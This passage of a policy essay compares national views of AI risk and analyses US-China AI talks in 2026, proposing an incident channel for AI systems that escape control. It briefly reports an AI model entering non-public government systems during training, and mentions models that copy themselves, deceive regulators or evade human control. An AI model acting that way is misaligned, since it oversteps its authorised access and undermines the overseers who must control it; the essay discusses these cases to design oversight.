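### China over time, Russians abroad, and Britain

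Between 2020 and 2024, concern about losing control of AI spread from a few Chinese scientists to much of the country's technical elite. In June 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's release, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence devoted a full day to frontier AI safety, with leading Chinese and Western scientists taking part. Confucianism can't by itself have caused this four-year change, because it has existed for about 2,500 years.

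Concern about jobs rose just as quickly. Sheehan reports in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* that fear of AI displacing workers rose sharply over two years among ordinary people, policy experts and, as far as outsiders can tell, senior officials.

Culture might still affect how people respond to a new danger. The Chinese case also can't show which of the faster-changing causes mattered most, because better models, more contact with foreign scientists and greater official interest all came at the same time.

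Russian speakers who work abroad share a language with colleagues in Moscow but not a government or an employer. Ilya Sutskever, a Russian-born co-founder of OpenAI, helped lead its research on controlling superintelligence and later co-founded the company Safe Superintelligence. But he left Russia at five, so his career is weak evidence about Russian academic culture. Alexey Turchin has written about extinction since the 2000s while remaining part of the Russian-language debate.

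The emigration of 2022 allows a better test, though nobody seems to have tried it. Someone could match researchers who left that year with colleagues from the same departments who stayed, and compare what both groups published before and after. If the two groups had similar interests until 2022, and then only the emigrants began writing about extinction, institutions would be the likely cause. The earlier papers are essential because people who chose to leave may already have thought differently.

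Britain helps separate the effect of law from other causes. The Future of Humanity Institute opened in 2005 and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012, when Britain was still in the EU and subject to the same data protection rules as France. Those rules didn't prevent the study of extinction, which began too early for Brexit to have caused it. Britain also had philosophers with close links to American donors and forums, and from 2010 the AI company DeepMind was in London. These advantages overlap too much for the British case alone to show which was decisive. Britain's legal and philosophical traditions also differ from France's.

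Britain may differ from the continent mostly in its institutes and government policy. The London survey found no substantial difference between the worries of researchers in Britain and elsewhere, and the 2026 interviews place British researchers with the German sceptics.

### Whether newspapers set the agenda

In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos studied English-language online news from six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used GPT-4o to summarise the harms reported in 12,385 articles and sort them into seven categories. The table gives the percentage of articles that mention each of three of these categories, and also lists left-wing and right-wing American outlets separately. An article can count in more than one category.

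| Outlets | Economic, social and environmental harm | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxic content |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 44.6 | 32.5 | 24.2 |
| United States | 37.3 | 31.1 | 20.2 |
| United Kingdom | 36.8 | 38.0 | 21.2 |
| Australia | 34.5 | 38.6 | 20.5 |
| India | 28.9 | 34.5 | 15.5 |
| Israel | 25.1 | 34.9 | 25.9 |
| US, left-wing only | 36.7 | 36.2 | 24.9 |
| US, right-wing only | 25.7 | 43.1 | 36.1 |

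Political differences within a country can matter about as much as differences between countries. On discrimination, the American left and right are 11 points apart, slightly more than any two countries. The two sides also differ within each category. Right-wing outlets complained of AI biased against conservatives, while left-wing outlets reported on mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of colour. On AI safety failures, right-wing outlets wrote about human extinction and left-wing ones about guardrails that are easy to break.

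Allaham and colleagues offer only indirect evidence on whether the press influences academics. They compared the news with the documents in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a collection of published lists of AI risks. Misinformation ranked last of the seven categories in those documents but higher in the news, so academics and journalists don't simply share priorities. The comparison is loose because someone who compiles a list of risks tries to include everything, not just what seems most worrying.

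The sample also has no outlets from China, Russia or the EU, and the researchers could download only 17.5 percent of the articles they wanted, partly because of paywalls. To test whether the press influences academics, one would need to check whether a subject becomes common in newspapers before or after it becomes common in journals. Academics could easily be influencing the press instead, since journalists interview professors.

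### The explanations against four cases

"Partly" in this table means that the explanation is compatible with the case but would not have predicted it with any confidence.

| Explanation | Chinese concern about loss of control rises after 2020 | Privacy leads in Chinese ethics articles | Britain gets extinction institutes while in the EU | Russian mathematicians and political scientists differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
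| Culture | No, the change is too fast | No, it predicts the opposite | Partly, through different philosophical traditions | No, they share a culture |
| State priorities and censorship | Partly, but scientists spoke before leaders | Partly, since foreign companies are safe to criticise | No, donors and universities led | Partly, if ministries fund the fields differently |
| Existing law | No, the binding rules were about content | Partly, through borrowed European law | No, France had the same data protection rules | No, they live under the same laws |
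| Strategic interest | Partly, since China wants a place in global talks | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Partly, if each profession promotes its own expertise |
| Closeness to frontier models | Yes, the sharpest rise follows ChatGPT | No clear prediction | No, the Oxford institute is older than DeepMind | No, neither group is close |
| Mix of disciplines | Partly, since computer scientists led | Partly, since nearly all the authors were in social science or philosophy | Partly, since philosophers led | Yes |
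| Borrowed ideas and targeted funding | Yes, through joint papers and meetings | Yes, through European guidelines | Yes, through links to American donors | Partly, if they read different foreign authors |

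## What the differences mean for international safety cooperation

Two governments can adopt the same safety measure without agreeing on why. American officials might want chatbots to refuse questions about nerve gas because a terrorist could use the answers, while Chinese regulators might want the same refusal because the material is illegal. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an "incompletely theorized agreement". Such agreements are common in law, where judges often reach the same verdict for different reasons.

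The approach works less well when a measure has a second use. Methods that make a model refuse questions about weapons also work for censorship, so an American laboratory that shared them might be helping censors. Incident reports carry a similar risk, because a report that includes a misbehaving AI agent's full logs shows a foreign government what particular people typed.

Different reasons can also lead to different tests. A regulator worried about harmful content will check whether the model gives a dangerous recipe. Someone worried about weapons will check whether the model gets a person closer to a working weapon than a search engine would. A model that refuses to give the recipe but corrects a chemist's mistakes would pass the first test and fail the second.

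### Where American and Chinese documents overlap

In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui and colleagues looked for topics the two countries might discuss productively. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American. The government documents came from a policy database and a Concordia AI report, and the rest were mostly white papers and model release papers from companies. The team left out international declarations because it wanted to know what each side tells its audience at home.

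Researchers fluent in both languages read the documents line by line and sorted 430 passages by risk and by method of governance. They called the overlap on a topic strong if nearly all the passages agreed, moderate if they also found important differences, and weak if most of the evidence pointed to different understandings. Two researchers judged each case separately and settled disagreements by discussion, but the paper doesn't report how often they disagreed.

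| Overlap | Risks | Methods of governance |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users, unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety, consulting outside groups |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions, bias, unexplained decisions, dangerous capabilities, weak cybersecurity | Outside audits, licensing or registration, watermarks, model evaluations, adversarial testing |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments, disclosure of information, controls on inputs, liability, pilot schemes |

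The label "moderate" can obscure differences in how the two countries treat dangerous capabilities. Chinese and American documents both mention chemical and biological weapons, but the Chinese state-affiliated think tank CAICT tested models for hazardous chemicals as a content security issue, in the same category as gambling and pornography. Chinese documents also mentioned models that copy themselves or evade human control, though much less often than American ones.

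Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that the two governments discuss how to test models for dangerous capabilities and how to keep models that have them from terrorists and criminals. They would leave the reliability of commercial products to standards bodies and leave newer ideas, such as registering models above a certain amount of computing power, to unofficial talks.

The weak rating for disclosure is discouraging for anyone who wants the countries to report incidents to each other. The weak rating for privacy is less convincing. Zhu and Jiang both found that Chinese scholars write about privacy often, and the team acknowledges that it may have missed common ground in China's personal data law, which is not specific to AI. This rating is not a good reason for a European negotiator to drop privacy from talks with China.

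The two sets of documents also come from different kinds of institutions. Executive-branch documents supplied 161 of the 189 American passages (85 percent), while companies supplied 115 of the 241 Chinese ones (48 percent). The comparison is therefore often between the White House and companies such as Alibaba or Tencent. Much of the American material came from President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Donald Trump revoked in January 2025. China's position has also changed, since its later safety frameworks discuss loss of control more.

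The team points out that a topic countries agree on is not necessarily a useful one for cooperation. For example, two countries may agree completely that AI should be reliable and have little left to discuss.

### Who takes part

The United States, China and Ukraine signed the Bletchley Declaration at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, but Russia did not. The declaration covered human rights, privacy and fairness as well as catastrophic misuse and loss of control, so most signatories could find their own concerns in it, and it did not require them to act. At the Seoul summit six months later, China did not join the governments' statement, although the Chinese company Zhipu AI signed the pledges for developers.

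Unofficial talks, known as Track II dialogues, can be more specific. The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, which began in 2019, has produced parallel glossaries. In November 2024 the US and Chinese governments affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The dialogue covers a similar subject, but there is no public evidence that it led to that statement. It has no Russian team.

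The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring scientists together. Their first joint statement, from Ditchley in England, called for coordinated global action. The next, from Beijing, set "red lines" that no AI system should cross, including copying itself without human approval and deceiving regulators. Nobody from a Russian institution seems to have signed either statement.

The term "red lines" could easily cause a misunderstanding. CAICT later renamed the category that included hazardous chemicals "bottom lines/red lines", so its testers use the phrase to cover forbidden content. Diplomats could agree to "test every model against the red lines" while having two different tests in mind.

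The International AI Safety Report 2026 is the broadest scientific effort. Bengio and colleagues handle disagreement partly by including senior advisers who fear catastrophe, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and others who are sceptical of such warnings, such as Arvind Narayanan and Thomas Dietterich. Governments nominate an advisory panel, but it gives only technical feedback, and the writers have full discretion over the content. Because the report makes no policy recommendations, a government can accept the evidence without committing to a remedy, but this leaves the hardest disagreements for others to settle.

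China and Ukraine each nominated a panel member. The published list includes neither the United States nor Russia. American researchers are still among the writers, but no writer or senior adviser is listed at a Russian institution. Two Tsinghua professors, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, are senior advisers, and a writer comes from Concordia AI. The companies that reviewed the text include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but no Chinese developer.

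Bengio and colleagues leave broader concerns such as human rights and privacy to other bodies, including the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly approved the panel's 40 members in February 2026, over American objections. The members include Chinese and American scientists and a Russian specialist in AI regulation, Andrei Neznamov.

| Forum | Participants | Russian presence |
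|---|---|---|
| Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue | American and Chinese security experts | None |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Mainly Chinese and Western scientists | None apparent |
| Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU | Did not sign |
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Researchers, with a panel nominated by over 30 countries and organisations | No nominee on the published list |
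| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | One member |
| US-China AI dialogue | Two governments | None |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Governments | Founding member |

Russia's absence has more to do with the war in Ukraine than with what its scholars study. Russian mathematicians and philosophers write about AI escaping human control, and an organiser who wanted a Russian contribution on that subject could invite them individually. If the organiser invited only political scientists, they would probably discuss sovereignty instead.

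### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The current talks are the second attempt at a government dialogue on AI between the United States and China. Xi Jinping and Biden agreed to start the first in San Francisco in November 2023, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024. The nuclear statement followed in November 2024. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that the Geneva channel did not continue after the change of American president, mainly because of how the American side had staffed it.

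Trump and Xi agreed to try again when Trump visited China in May 2026. On 20 September the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the talks left out American controls on chip exports. During Xi's visit to Washington that week, the leaders agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for incidents.

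The Chinese and U.S. governments use different names for the dialogue they agreed to hold. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) refers to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, but a reader of Bostrom might assume the dialogue covers only machines far more capable than people.

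Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said the two sides would also share methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary did not mention this. In Shenzhen, Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and, repeating a phrase from his July speech, for keeping AI under human control. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports no remarks by Trump on AI.

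The next day Bessent announced in an interview that the leaders had also agreed on military AI. The scope of the agreement is unclear from AsiaOne's report, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved. Software that picks the target for a single drone strike would fall under the first version but perhaps not the second. Xinhua's report of the meeting doesn't mention the agreement.

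As of mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the incident channel, which incidents would qualify or what either side should do after an alert.

China is meanwhile building its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters in Shanghai. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to found it. Its aims are to promote cooperation and ensure that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela among the founders, as well as 10 African and 12 Asian countries. Fudan University (2026) reports that at least seven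 more countries, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed on 31 July.

These reports don't list the United States or any EU country among the organisation's members. It could suit talks about access to AI, which matters greatly to poorer countries, but it is a poor place to report accidents with American models. The Russian government's membership also doesn't guarantee that Russian researchers will take part.

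### A worked agenda: reporting loss-of-control incidents

Suppose negotiators want the new channel to carry reports of AI systems that escape control. They first need a definition. The one from Tsinghua's security centre, CISS, is too broad for an alarm system, while the International AI Safety Report's applies only when a warning would come too late. A workable definition might have two conditions:

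1. An AI system did something that its operator had not authorised and that no person had directed it to do.
2. The system reached computers outside the organisation running it, or the operator tried to stop it and failed.

OpenAI disclosed that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service in June 2026, during internal training and evaluation. The company found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. The channel would carry a report of this incident, provided nobody had told the model to go there. A terrorist's use of a chatbot to plan an attack would fail the first condition, and a chatbot's insults against a government would fail the second, so the channel would not carry reports about political speech.

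**Reasons to join.** The Chinese and American governments each have reason to fear that the other will mistake an accident for an attack. If a Chinese AI agent began probing an American power company, American officials could not tell at first whether hackers were directing it. A quick message from Beijing that the activity was unintended might prevent retaliation. China would get early warning about American models, which its security minister has described as a possible threat to critical infrastructure.

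*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* collects Chinese experts' views from May 2026. Xiao Qian, deputy director of CISS, warned of malfunctions that look like attacks and wanted narrow cooperation, including communication about incidents and joint or parallel exercises. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University listed loss of control and incident reporting among the subjects to discuss.

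The EU already requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to the Commission, so a common form would save work. European negotiators would probably also want reports on discrimination, most of which the two conditions exclude. A separate scheme with longer deadlines would suit those reports better than a wider definition. Russia might welcome warnings about foreign models but would hesitate to reveal where its hospitals and power stations depend on them.

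No government would disclose the weights of its companies' models, details of military systems or unfixed software flaws. American companies would worry that disclosure could lead to lawsuits. Cai says China would not accept "being folded passively" into compliance frameworks that the United States alone defines, which rules out a system in which Americans judge what Chinese companies report.

The first message about an incident should be short and the same for both sides. It could give the time, what the system did, whether it is still running, what kinds of outside computers it reached and whom to call. It should leave out users' names and conversations, because including them would turn a safety report into a surveillance tool. Officials could mark an incident as "suspected", since they will rarely know the cause within the first hour.

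Only the government channel could work that fast. The failure of the Geneva talks suggests that a permanent office of career officials in each country should run it. Other groups could do the slower work. The Brookings and CISS teams could compare definitions, scientists could use their dialogues to draw up a list of warning signs, and the UN panel could publish annual totals.

A channel between only the United States and China would leave out other countries affected by an incident, such as Australia, where OpenAI's model entered a system. The two governments could each promise to warn any country whose computers an escaped system had reached. That promise would cover Russia even if it were not invited to the talks.

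**A check on compliance.** Silence could mean that nothing happened or that someone hid it. Unannounced test messages would show whether anyone answers. To estimate how much goes unreported, each government could compare the other's reports with incidents that journalists or researchers found independently. If *r* is the number reported through the channel, *p* the number found independently and *b* the number on both lists, the estimated total is

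N = r × p ÷ b

With 12 incidents reported, ten found independently and six on both lists, the estimated total is 20, so the government reported about 60 percent of incidents. The true share is probably lower, because the formula assumes that the two lists are independent. Spectacular incidents are more likely to appear on both, which makes the estimated total too small.

A government could also abuse the channel by launching a cyberattack and then claiming that an AI system had done it by accident. Recipients of a report should therefore not have to accept its explanation, and the reporting side should have to stop the activity immediately. Even then, recipients would probably be suspicious of the first few reports.

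### Differing priorities or mistrust

If Chinese regulators mainly want to control content and Americans mainly want to prevent catastrophe, they may sign the same agreement and then carry out different policies. The two meanings of "red lines" show how that could happen. The weak overlap on risk assessments and disclosure suggests that the two countries would disagree over details even if they trusted each other.

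Recent events point more strongly to rivalry. Governments' aims for AI evidently affect cooperation more than their scholars' concerns do. The Geneva channel lapsed when the American presidency changed hands, although scholars' priorities had not suddenly changed. In Shenzhen, Xi called for safety cooperation while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The two countries' academic reputations would have suggested the reverse.

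The United States and China also act on their mistrust of each other. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, and Bessent called America's technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Asia Times (2026) reported that, before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the AI race. These events give some support to the view that risk claims serve national strategy, since each side can dismiss the other's safety proposals as an attempt to slow it down.

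The United States and Europe disagree about privacy and regulation but don't regard each other as military rivals. Both joined an international network of AI safety institutes in 2024, and its members, which don't include China, have tested models together. Different priorities didn't prevent that cooperation, though alliances and existing contacts made it easier.

Rivals can still reach some agreements. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on nuclear safety during the Cold War, and the Biden administration secured the 2024 nuclear statement while repeatedly expanding its chip controls. That statement was brief and revealed no secrets. Incident reports require more disclosure, so mistrust is likely to limit them sooner.

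How the two governments use the channel may show which obstacle is greater. If they agree on a clear reporting threshold and then report almost nothing, even after incidents that later become public, mistrust is the likely cause. If many reports arrive and officials dismiss most of them as trivial, the two sides probably never agreed on what counts as an incident. Trump and Xi's next chance to settle the threshold is at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.
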